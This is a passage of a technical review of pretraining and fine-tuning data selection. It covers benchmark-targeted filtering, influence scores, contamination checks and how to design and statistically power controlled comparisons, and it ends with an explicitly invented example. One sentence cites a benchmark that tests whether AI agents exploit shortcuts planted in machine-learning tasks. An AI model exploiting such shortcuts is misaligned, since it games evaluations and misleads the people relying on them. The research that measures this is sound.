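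The flat average on the other four tasks includes a large improvement on one task that was offset by a drop on another, so it is not clear evidence of a distribution-match gain. On DCLM, keeping the best-matching 20% of the data raised LAMBADA accuracy from 60.7% to 64.3%, as much as the average gain on the targets. BoolQ accuracy fell from 62.0% to 57.8%, though it varied by up to 2.5 points between seeds. CommonsenseQA accuracy stayed near 20%, the chance level for five options, so that task could hardly have shown a gain. *GDPevo* similarly argues that when an agent's training tasks have nothing in common with the test, a lack of improvement doesn't show that the agent can't learn.

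Results from the larger models and a second prompt format also suggest that some of the gain carried over. The table shows the lead over random selection in percentage points, first with no examples in the prompt and then with five worked examples.

| Corpus and parameters | Seven targets | Four others | LAMBADA alone | Seven targets, five examples | Four others, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
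| DCLM, 1.34B | 3.6 | −0.4 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| FineWeb-Edu, 1.34B | 2.7 | 0.8 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| DCLM, 3.33B | 3.3 | 0.8 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| FineWeb-Edu, 3.33B | 1.8 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

With five examples in the prompt, the filter's lead over random selection on the other four tasks was between a third and three quarters of its lead on the targets. Individual figures are noisy, but the filter outperformed random selection in all four settings.

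Some of the gain within the target group also came from more than matching each benchmark's own vocabulary. HellaSwag and a similar benchmark, SWAG, supply 84% of the words in the combined target, while ARC-Easy supplies about 1%. Yet the smaller DCLM model gained 6.0 points on ARC-Easy, 6.3 on HellaSwag and 2.8 on SWAG. ARC-Easy's words had little effect on which documents the filter kept, so the gain on ARC-Easy probably came from a more general property of those documents.

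### Changing the target

Kim and colleagues then filtered for BoolQ, SocialIQA and LAMBADA instead, and tested the resulting models on both groups of tasks. On FineWeb-Edu, changing the target replaced 55% of the selected documents. The results are percent accuracies for 3.33-billion-parameter models, averaged over three seeds.

| Corpus | Documents selected for | Original seven tasks | Three new targets |
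|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM | Original seven | 66.3 | 59.4 |
| DCLM | Three new targets | 61.3 | 59.6 |
| DCLM | Random | 63.0 | 58.4 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Original seven | 64.6 | 53.9 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Three new targets | 61.1 | 54.5 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Random | 62.8 | 52.6 |

Selecting for the three new targets lowered accuracy on the original seven by about 1.7 points relative to random selection. Kim and colleagues argue that this rules out the simple explanation that any text resembling a benchmark helps on every benchmark.

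In the other direction, much of the gain carried over. Documents chosen for the original seven tasks raised accuracy on the three new targets by 1.0 and 1.3 points, compared with 1.2 and 1.9 for documents chosen for those three tasks directly. Transfer between two groups of tasks can evidently be good in one direction and negative in the other, so it is risky to draw a general conclusion from a single held-out task.

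### What a word count can rule out

The filter ignores word order, so shuffling a page's words wouldn't change its score. A selection method can therefore produce a benchmark gain of several points without detecting reasoning or anything else about what a text teaches. If influence scores achieve a similar gain on the same target, the gain alone is no evidence that they selected text that builds a skill.

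But the experiment doesn't show that the models learned only word frequencies. The filter selected ordinary web pages by their vocabulary, but the models trained on the full text with its word order intact. Pages that use the right words are often about relevant topics. A page full of words about cooking probably explains what cooks do and in what order, which is useful knowledge for HellaSwag.

Word frequencies also fail to predict accuracy on some tests. On BLiMP, a test of English grammar, the model trained on DCLM scored 61.0% and the one trained on FineWeb-Edu 80.9%, although DCLM had the lower UCE. Kim and colleagues studied models without instruction tuning, mostly on tests that compare the probabilities of possible answers. Their results may not extend to models that have had further training or that write out their answers.

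### Selecting by similarity to benchmark examples

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) pursues resemblance to benchmarks deliberately, with a method called benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR). It has three steps:

1. Convert the benchmark examples and 10 million sampled web documents into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning.
2. Let each benchmark example rank the documents by similarity, and score every document by the best rank it receives from any example.
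3. Train a fast classifier to predict which documents score in the top tenth, and use it to filter the whole corpus.

The researchers trained more than 500 models to compare BETR with other filters. When they selected data for ten standard benchmarks and tested on the same ten, BETR needed 21% of the compute that unfiltered data needed to reach the same accuracy. Compared with DCLM-Baseline, a strong general-purpose quality filter, it needed 55% of the compute on one corpus and about 40% on the other.

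They also selected data for one benchmark at a time. Each row below describes a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 140 billion tokens, and the figures are accuracy in percent. TriviaQA tests general knowledge.

| Data selected for | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | LAMBADA | TriviaQA | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 51.4 | 58.1 | 63.3 | 25.3 | 58.1 |
| SciQ | 51.2 | 57.6 | 57.9 | 24.8 | 57.5 |
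| HellaSwag | 40.3 | 61.5 | 68.2 | 15.6 | 54.1 |
| LAMBADA | 31.1 | 53.1 | 75.5 | 25.5 | 52.1 |
| TriviaQA | 43.7 | 50.4 | 67.0 | 48.8 | 58.7 |
| All ten benchmarks | 49.7 | 59.9 | 74.0 | 40.4 | 62.3 |

Every narrow selection did well on its own benchmark and badly on some others. Accuracy on TriviaQA, for instance, was 48.8% with data selected for that benchmark and 15.6% with data selected for HellaSwag. But the gains extended to closely related tests. Data selected for SciQ, a set of science questions, did almost as well on ARC-Challenge as data selected for ARC-Challenge itself. The model may have learned more science, but the two benchmarks also share a style of question, and this comparison can't separate the effects of subject and style.

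Kim and colleagues reran BETR with their own seven targets, which gives a useful test of the word-frequency measure. On DCLM, BETR raised the smaller model's target accuracy by 4.1 points over random selection but improved UCE by only 0.09 bits. The line fitted to their own filter would predict a gain of about 1.3 points from that improvement. Word frequencies don't account for the remaining 2.8 points, but that remainder isn't an estimate of skill either, because accuracy on the other four tasks fell by 5.2 points and LAMBADA fell by 17.7. BETR had presumably favoured particular subjects or kinds of text, which a word count measures only roughly.

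Lower accuracy on other tasks can have causes besides specialisation. DSIR, the older method based on words and phrases, lowered LAMBADA accuracy by 8.9 points in the same setting. DSIR gives each word and pair of words in a document a score and adds the scores up. Most are negative, so it tends to choose short documents, while LAMBADA requires a model to follow a long passage. When Kim and colleagues used the average score instead of the sum, the drop shrank to 3.8 points or a little less. The figure is uncertain because they trained that version with only one seed.

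### Broad targets

The BETR experiments with a broader target give reason to doubt that all selection aimed at benchmarks produces a narrow model, though these results might suggest it. The researchers selected data for 39 benchmarks that did not overlap with the standard ten, and trained 7-billion-parameter models on 1.4 trillion tokens. The table gives average scores for one of their two corpora.

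| Selection | Ten standard benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| BETR, for the standard ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| BETR, for the other 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 |

Without filtering, the average on the ten standard tests was 63.3. Selecting data for those ten tests added 3.2 points, and selecting for the other 39 added 1.7, so about half of the gain didn't depend on targeting the ten directly. On the second corpus, the gains were 2.6 and 1.7 points. Selected data can therefore closely resemble its target and still improve a model on tests not used to select it.

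The first row shows the drawback of a narrower target. Data selected for the standard ten gave the best results on those ten and the worst on the other 39, even though the ten are fairly varied by the standards of data selection research, covering science, general knowledge, common sense and language understanding.

The number of target benchmarks also affected accuracy on the standard ten. When the researchers added targets from the 39 benchmarks in random order, accuracy didn't improve between one target and five, but rose steadily after that. This held for two random orders and both corpora.

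The gain did not carry over evenly, however. On the corpus in the table, half of the 1.7-point gain came from MMLU, which rose from 54.6% to 63.1%, while HellaSwag and two other benchmarks fell slightly. Benchmarks that don't overlap can still be similar, so some of the 39 may have resembled MMLU in subject or format. The selection for the 39 had almost no lead over DCLM-Baseline in either column. Its lead on the standard ten was somewhat larger on the second corpus, at 0.7 points.

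In a separate comparison, the researchers used BETR to select web pages similar to whole collections of text instead of benchmarks. Selecting pages similar to a set of generated mathematics exercises gave an average of 60.4 on the standard ten benchmarks, close to the 60.9 from targeting the 39 benchmarks and well above the 56.0 from unfiltered data. Selecting pages similar to Wikipedia gave 55.9. Mathematics exercises probably share little subject matter with tests of common sense and trivia, so perhaps pages that pose and answer questions help on many tests, whatever their topic.

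Narrow selection also became less useful as training compute grew. With $10^{20}$ operations, models did best when trained on the top 3% of the corpus, and with $10^{23}$ they did best on about the top 30%. The data was selected for the same standard ten tests used to evaluate the models, so larger models benefited from more varied data even on the targeted tests.

### Influence-based selection with several targets

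BETR and the word-frequency filter select text that looks like the target, whereas influence scores can be high for text that looks unrelated to it. *DsDm* (Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry, 2024) was an early test of whether influence-based selection helps on tasks outside the target.

DsDm uses a version of TRAK to estimate how much training on each of 217 million C4 passages would change the loss on every target question. It averages the estimates across questions and keeps the passages with the largest predicted reduction in loss. Like any sum of influence scores, the prediction doesn't account for near-copies among the passages.

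Engstrom and colleagues first selected training data for one task at a time and tested on separate questions from that task. On all four tasks, a model with 125 million parameters trained on data selected by their method, DsDm, did at least as well as one trained with ten times the compute on random data. DSIR and a classifier that chose text similar to the target task didn't consistently beat random selection, and didn't help on two of the tasks.

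The passages DsDm selected often didn't resemble the target. For SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia excerpts, DSIR and the classifier selected text that looked more like Wikipedia. DsDm selected passages related to answering questions, but usually in other formats. For two other tasks, many of its selections looked like nonsense. The gains on new questions show that the scores weren't just estimation artefacts, and surface resemblance is unlikely to explain those gains. The gains could still be specific to the target task in a less visible way.

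To test for broader gains, Engstrom and colleagues selected training data for three tasks together: SQuAD for reading comprehension, LAMBADA for language understanding and Jeopardy for world knowledge. They then tested models with up to 1.8 billion parameters on a varied set of other benchmarks. Models trained on the selected data matched models trained on random data with twice the compute, while none of the similarity-based methods beat random selection. They had chosen the three targets to represent the main types of benchmark they expected to use, so the other benchmarks were new tests but of similar types to the targets.

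MATES supports a more modest version of this result. Its gain was small, at just over a point, but unlike most gains from targeted selection, it was entirely outside the target benchmark.

### Losses outside the target

Fine-tuning can also damage abilities that the target doesn't measure. Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, propose a selection method that limits this damage. It requires a reference set, a collection of prompts on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. The method first works out the best small change to the parameters:

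$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; -(F+\alpha I)^{-1} g_{\text{target}}$$

$F$ is the Fisher information on the reference set, which measures how much a step in each direction would change the model's answers there. A smaller constant $\alpha$ makes the method avoid such changes more strictly. The formula resembles the influence formula but divides by the sensitivity of the reference answers instead of the curvature of the training loss.

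For example, suppose the target gradient is (2, 1), and only the first parameter affects the reference answers, with a sensitivity of 9. Ordinary gradient descent would move the first parameter twice as far as the second. With $\alpha = 1$, SAFE-DRIFT's step is proportional to (0.2, 1), so it moves the second parameter five times as far as the first. The method then searches for training examples whose combined gradients come closest to this step. With no limit on changes to the reference answers, it chooses examples whose gradients align with the target, as LESS does.

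Jung and colleagues tested it on 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2. In one experiment, they fine-tuned on medical exam questions to improve accuracy on MedQA, a different medical exam. In another, they fine-tuned on sympathetic conversations to improve emotional support. The table shows changes from the starting model in percentage points, averaged over three seeds. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and BBQ tests for social bias.

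| Training data | Test | Random | LESS | SAFE-DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | MedQA (target) | +3.3 | +2.1 | +1.5 |
| Medical questions | TruthfulQA | −6.9 | −6.2 | −3.8 |
| Medical questions | BBQ | −2.6 | +1.4 | +0.7 |
| Sympathetic conversations | GSM8K | +6.4 | +7.2 | +8.4 |
| Sympathetic conversations | MMLU | +3.0 | +3.9 | +4.4 |

In the medical experiment, every method lost more on TruthfulQA than it gained on MedQA. SAFE-DRIFT roughly halved the loss but had the smallest gain on MedQA. Jung and colleagues attribute the trade-off to overlap between the two tasks. About 77% of the candidate examples would have helped with MedQA partly by moving the model in directions that also affected the reference answers.

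Random medical questions caused slightly more damage than LESS's selections did, so the damage wasn't specific to influence-based selection. LESS also had a smaller target gain than random selection in three of the four experiments, which included medicine, programming and instruction-following. The differences were mostly within the noise, but they give no sign that accepting a loss elsewhere led to a larger gain on the target.

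The conversation experiment had the opposite result, with gains on both tests outside the target. Only 8% of the candidates had overlapping effects, and Jung and colleagues suggest that emotional support draws on the same general knowledge and reasoning as the other two tests. They may be right, but a gain of six to eight points on school mathematics from sympathetic conversations is surprising, and randomly chosen conversations produced most of it. A change in how the model sets out its answers could also produce such a gain, so a gain on a distant task needs as much checking as a gain on the target.

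### Test items and test practice in the training data

A training corpus may contain the test questions, which would raise both the word match and the accuracy. Kim and colleagues searched their corpora for 13-word sequences that also appeared in a benchmark. For nine of twelve benchmarks, fewer than 0.3% of items had a match in any corpus. The highest rate was 11%, for BoolQ in FineWeb-Edu, but each BoolQ question comes with the relevant passage, so having seen the passage before wouldn't reveal the answer.

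They then dropped the test items that overlapped with the corpus, which changed the filter's lead over random selection by at most 0.05 points. For DCLM, they also removed every matching document from the corpus, repeated the selection and trained new models with 1.34 billion parameters. The lead fell from 4.1 points to 3.4, which could be retraining noise. Copied test items therefore explain little or none of the gain.

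This kind of search finds only exact wording. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which tests whether AI agents exploit shortcuts planted in machine-learning tasks, cites earlier work showing that paraphrased test items can escape it. Contamination can also come through datasets derived from a benchmark. The BETR researchers didn't try to remove test items from their second corpus, because it includes 1.9 trillion tokens of text rephrased by language models and matching wouldn't have found the rephrased items. Removing matches from the first corpus lowered average accuracy by only 0.2 points. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* uses a more thorough check that combines exact matching with a search for near-duplicates and a comparison of meaning.

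A training corpus can prepare a model for a particular test even if it contains no test items. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. For instance, a developer might include many multiple-choice questions because the best-known benchmarks use them. This isn't cheating, but it makes models hard to compare if some have had more practice than others. To correct for this, the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same task-specific data before testing it on MMLU and GSM8K. The advantage of newer models over older ones trained with similar compute then largely disappeared.

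The same adjustment can help interpret a gain from data selection. If a model trained on selected data leads one trained on random data by four points, and the lead falls to one point after both are fine-tuned on the same practice questions, a little practice could supply most of the original lead. Kim and colleagues' prompts with five worked examples are a weaker version of this test because they show both models the format without further training. With these prompts, the lead on the seven targets shrank only slightly in three of the four settings, so unfamiliarity with the format probably explains little of it. But practice questions can teach content as well as format, so a lead that disappears after fine-tuning might still have included some real knowledge.

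## Designing the comparison and reading its result

Testing whether a ranking picks out data that build a skill requires training several models that differ only in how their data were chosen. Top-ranked data can beat random data for many reasons, including the mix of sources, the length of the examples and their vocabulary, and testing each explanation requires a separate training set. The procedure below tests one ranking, on the model that produced it, for one target benchmark.

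### Split the target set

The comparison needs two separate sets of benchmark questions: scoring items, which may be used to compute the influence scores, and evaluation items, which nobody uses until training is over. If the same questions serve both purposes, a gain may come from text that happens to help with those questions. Su and colleagues kept the two sets separate in their GSM8K experiment. Questions about the same passage, or paraphrases of the same problem, should go in the same set. If an existing ranking was computed using the whole benchmark, the evaluation items need to be new questions.

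The evaluation items must also be absent from the training pool. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek. They found that 175 of their 450 logic questions shared a 13-word sequence with the training data, because both came from the same collection. Removing those questions changed some models' scores by 0.7 points and others' by as much as 22.2, so the overlap had distorted comparisons between models as well as their scores.

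The scoring items should resemble the evaluation items. Nayak and colleagues prove a bound on test loss that includes the distance from the selected data to the scoring items and the distance from the scoring items to the test. Better selection can reduce only the first distance. A poor result with eight unrepresentative scoring items may therefore be weak evidence against the scoring method.

### Fix the budget and the recipe

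Every training run should use the same number of tokens, the same starting model and the same optimiser settings. Matching the number of examples isn't enough, because a set with longer examples contains more text. Any gradient-based methods being compared should also use the same gradients. In the *SAFE-DRIFT* experiments, all the gradient-based methods used the same projected gradients, so that differences in the results would come from the selection rules.

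Two more models are useful for reference. One is the starting model with no further training, which Nayak and colleagues criticise many studies for leaving out. Without it, we can't tell a selection that improves the model from one that damages it less than the alternatives. The other is a model trained on the whole pool, which shows whether selection discarded useful data, although it has a larger training budget.

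### Choose the training sets

| Training set | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Top-ranked | – |
| Bottom-ranked | The order of the ranking makes no difference |
| Random | Any data from this pool would help as much |
| Random, matched for source and length | The mixture of sources or the length of the examples produced the gain |
| Random, matched for word frequency | Sharing the benchmark's vocabulary produced the gain |

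A lead over the bottom-ranked set alone is weak evidence, because that set may consist of broken text. A score that only detects broken text would still produce the lead.

The random comparison set has to match the top-ranked set on source and length jointly. This means dividing each source into length groups and drawing at random from each group as many examples as the top-ranked set has there. If the top-ranked set consists entirely of short word problems, the matched set will too, and the comparison then shows whether the scores distinguish among short word problems.

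The word-frequency set is a random draw from the pool's best word matches, as ranked by Kim and colleagues' filter. The cutoff for this ranking should give the set the same unigram cross-entropy (UCE) against the benchmark as the top-ranked set. On the web corpus DCLM, for example, matching a top-ranked set with a UCE of 10.87 bits would mean drawing from the best-matching 60% of documents. If the top-ranked set's UCE is no lower than a random set's, a closer match in word frequency can't explain its gain, and this control is unnecessary.

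The benchmark's word counts should come from the scoring items alone. This probably reduces accuracy very little. When Kim and colleagues rebuilt their counts without the test questions, the gap in UCE between filtered and random DCLM text changed only from 0.274 to 0.267 bits. They also give any benchmark word missing from the training text a count of one, since a count of zero would make the UCE infinite.

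### Measure more than accuracy

The comparison measures each trained model's loss, margin and accuracy on the evaluation items. It then measures accuracy on the same questions in a different format and on held-out tasks that need the same skill.

Changing the answer format can reverse a result. Twelve of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's fine-tuned models seemed to have lost about 3 points of accuracy on common-sense questions. When the researchers asked 300 of the same questions again and requested only the letter of the answer, the 3.0-point loss became a 1.7-point gain. But the new format has to suit the task. On logic questions, requesting only a letter reduced the original model's accuracy to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing. Recording how often a model fails to give its answer in the requested form also helps, because that failure can look like a lack of knowledge.

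Wording can have the same effect as format. Kirouane and Petrocheilos tested models on math problems translated into Greek, some by people and others by a language model from the same family that wrote the fine-tuning data. The original model scored 95.6% on the human translations and 90.7% on the machine translations. A fine-tuned model scored 93.6% and 95.3%, so it did better only on problems whose Greek resembled its training data. Testing on a few hundred questions from a different writer can therefore reveal a gain from distribution match that a search for copied questions would miss.

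### Calculate the number of runs

Suppose each training set gets $n$ runs, and accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of $s$. The difference between two sets' averages then has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/n}$. At the usual 5% level, a difference counts as real if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To pass that threshold 80% of the time, the true difference $d$ has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. Setting $d$ equal to $(1.96+0.84)\,s\sqrt{2/n}$ and solving for $n$ gives

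$$n = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2 s^2}{d^2}$$

| Standard deviation between runs | True gain | Runs per training set |
|---|---|---|
| 4.25 points | 12.2 points | 2 |
| 4.25 points | 1.3 points | 168 |
| 0.56 points | 1.3 points | 3 |

These figures come from different experiments, so the table illustrates the calculation and isn't a plan for any one study. The 4.25 points and the 12.2-point gain come from Su and colleagues' fine-tuning on GSM8K. The 0.56 points come from Kim and colleagues' pretraining runs on random data, averaged over seven benchmarks. The 1.3 points are MATES's gain over random selection. Three pretraining runs may also take far more compute than 168 short fine-tuning runs.

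The formula overstates the power of the comparison when $n$ is very small, because it treats $s$ as known. With two runs per set, a t-test, which allows for the uncertainty in $s$, would detect a true gain of 12.2 points only about 36% of the time. Reaching 80% would take four runs per set in the first row of the table and five in the last.

It is also hard to estimate $s$ from a few runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one model with three seeds and got accuracies of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The standard deviation is 4.4 points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.3 to 27.7. Since $n$ grows with the square of $s$, the required number of runs is more than 100 times larger at the top of that interval than at the bottom. The spread also seems to come more from one failed run than from ordinary scatter. In that run, the model gave no answer in the requested form to 41% of the questions.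 Publishing every run's score, not just the average, lets readers see such failures.

When retraining would take too much compute, *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes using the variation in a benchmark score over the last few checkpoints of a single run. This takes little compute and shows whether a benchmark is unstable, but it can't show what score a different seed would have produced.

### Separate the sources of noise

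Accuracy varies with the test items, the training seed and, for random sets, the draw of the data. Suppose someone makes $D$ random draws, trains $R$ models on each and tests them all on $M$ items. If the three kinds of variation are independent, the variance of the average accuracy is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{draw}}^2}{D}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{DR}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{item}}^2}{M}$$

Adding test items reduces only the last term. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech-recognition model with six different seeds and measured how unequally it served speakers with different accents. Enlarging the test from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings made the interval for item noise nine times narrower, but the standard deviation between seeds fell only from 1.27 to 1.22. In *The Free-Recipe Limit* (2026), by contrast, most of the noise within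 one test protocol came from the evaluation, where it is easier to reduce.

Training more seeds on the same random draw doesn't reduce the first term. If draws and seeds each have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the average of six models trained on one draw has a standard error of 0.54 points, leaving out item noise. Using a different draw for each model lowers that to 0.29 points with the same amount of training. Kim and colleagues found that the two kinds of variation were of similar size, so each run on random data should normally use a new draw.

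The candidate pool can matter even more. Su and colleagues' random sets scored 52.9%, 28.2% and 35.5% in their three pools, so results from different pools shouldn't be mixed. The 12.2-point gain is the average of the selection's leads over the random set in each pool, which were 8.7, 19.5 and 8.3 points. Its published 95% interval, 10.6 to 13.7 points, accounts only for noise from the test items. A t-test on the three leads gives a 95% interval from about −4 to 28 points, which includes zero. The version that recomputed all the gradients had more consistent leads, and its interval, from about 9 to 24 points, excludes zero.

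Held-out tasks need their own estimate of $s$. Across Ginjala and colleagues' six seeds, the error rate varied by 0.04 points on speech like the training data and by 8.57 points on speech from a different collection. The seed that did best on the familiar speech did worst on the other collection. The difference is smaller in Kim and colleagues' random runs on FineWeb-Edu, where the standard deviation was 0.41 points on the seven target benchmarks and 1.06 on the four others. By the formula, detecting a 1.3-point gain would take 2 runs per set on the target benchmarks and 11 on the others.

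### A selection benefit that disappeared

A study by Kirouane and Petrocheilos shows how much comparison with a random set can change how a result is interpreted. They scored 62,562 Greek reasoning examples by the structure of the reasoning, favouring reasoning in which an idea is tried, found flawed and corrected, and kept the top 15,607. Their score was not influence-based, but a random set can serve as a control for any score.

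| Training data | Examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 62,562 | 69.5 |
| Top-ranked by structure | 15,607 | 69.5 |
| Random | 15,607 | 69.0 |

A random quarter of the data did almost as well as the quarter chosen by score, so a smaller dataset was enough however the researchers chose it. The first two rows alone make it appear that the score identified the useful quarter. The researchers had predicted that selection by score would win by more than 2 points. An earlier comparison had also suggested that smaller selected sets were better, but those sets came from different versions of the corpus.

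They conclude that data selection does nothing, but the comparison can't establish this because each row reports a single score. If the standard deviation between runs was 4.4 points here too, the difference between two single runs has a 95% margin of about 12 points either way. Data selection could therefore still have a benefit, even though the comparison with the random set removed the evidence for one.

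### Read the pattern of results

| Pattern | Likely reading | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked data lower target loss no more than random data | Estimation artefacts, or selected examples that duplicate one another | Check the scores on random subsets, correcting the LDS for noise, and try quotas |
| Top and bottom sets do equally well | The ranking contains little usable information at this budget | Try a smaller budget |
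| Loss falls but margin does not rise | Right and wrong answers became likelier together | Rescore with the influence contrast |
| Margin rises but accuracy does not | The gains fell on questions far from the threshold | Count the questions with margins near zero |
| Accuracy rises no more than under the source-and-length control | The mixture or the length explains the gain | Set quotas and rank within them |
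| Accuracy rises no more than under the word-frequency control | The scores added nothing beyond a vocabulary match | Use the cheaper word filter, and check held-out tasks |
| Accuracy beats every control but the lead disappears in a new format | Distribution-match gain | Select with questions in several formats |
| Accuracy beats every control on the benchmark only | Distribution-match gain, or a very narrow skill | Add held-out tasks closer to the target |
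| Accuracy on held-out tasks beats every control | Capability gain | Repeat with another model |

A statistically insignificant difference counts as "equally well" only if the interval around it excludes the smallest gain worth having, which the tester should write down before training. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, as in the Greek study.

If the word-frequency control produces the same gain as influence-based selection, the influence scores weren't needed for that gain. The model may still have learned more than vocabulary, and only the held-out tasks can show what the gain consists of.

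The result in the last row of the table is the easiest to get by luck. With ten independent held-out tasks and no real effect, there is about a 40% chance that at least one task shows a significant result at the 5% level. Choosing the tasks in advance and judging their average avoids this problem. The tasks must also be easy enough for the models to score above chance.

### An invented case: fiction and a science quiz

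The following case and its numbers are invented. A developer has a pool of textbooks, encyclopedia articles and novels, and ranks the passages by their influence on a model's loss on a science quiz. Nearly all the novels score as harmful, and a colleague proposes deleting them because "fiction makes the model worse at science".

The developer splits the quiz, trains five models on each set and finds a standard deviation of 0.8 points between runs. With five runs per set, an accuracy difference of less than about 1.2 points could be noise. The last four columns give percent accuracy.

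| Training set | Loss | Margin | Quiz | Reworded quiz | Other science tests | Story comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked | 1.90 | 0.42 | 58.0 | 54.3 | 47.1 | 50.2 |
| Matched for word frequency | 1.93 | 0.40 | 57.6 | 54.1 | 47.3 | 51.0 |
| Matched for source and length | 1.97 | 0.37 | 56.9 | 54.0 | 47.0 | 50.6 |
| Random | 2.10 | 0.28 | 54.0 | 53.6 | 46.9 | 54.8 |
| Bottom-ranked, mostly novels | 2.31 | 0.15 | 50.3 | 52.8 | 46.5 | 58.4 |

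The loss, margin and quiz accuracy all follow the ranking, so the negative scores for fiction aren't estimation artefacts. The top-ranked set beats the random set by 4.0 points on the quiz, but it does not clearly beat either matched set, and its lead over the random set falls to 0.7 points when the developer rewords the questions. On the other science tests, even the top and bottom sets are only 0.6 points apart. Those tests can detect an improvement, because a model trained on twice as many textbook passages scores 50% on them. These results suggest a distribution-match gain.

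The developer then trains on the top-ranked set plus the novels, with nothing removed. Quiz accuracy is 57.7%, about the same as without the novels. The novels had lowered the quiz score mainly by replacing textbooks in a fixed budget. A developer who cares only about this quiz should still leave them out when the budget is limited. But the results give no reason to think that fiction damages the model's knowledge of science, and deleting the novels would lower the story comprehension score by several points.
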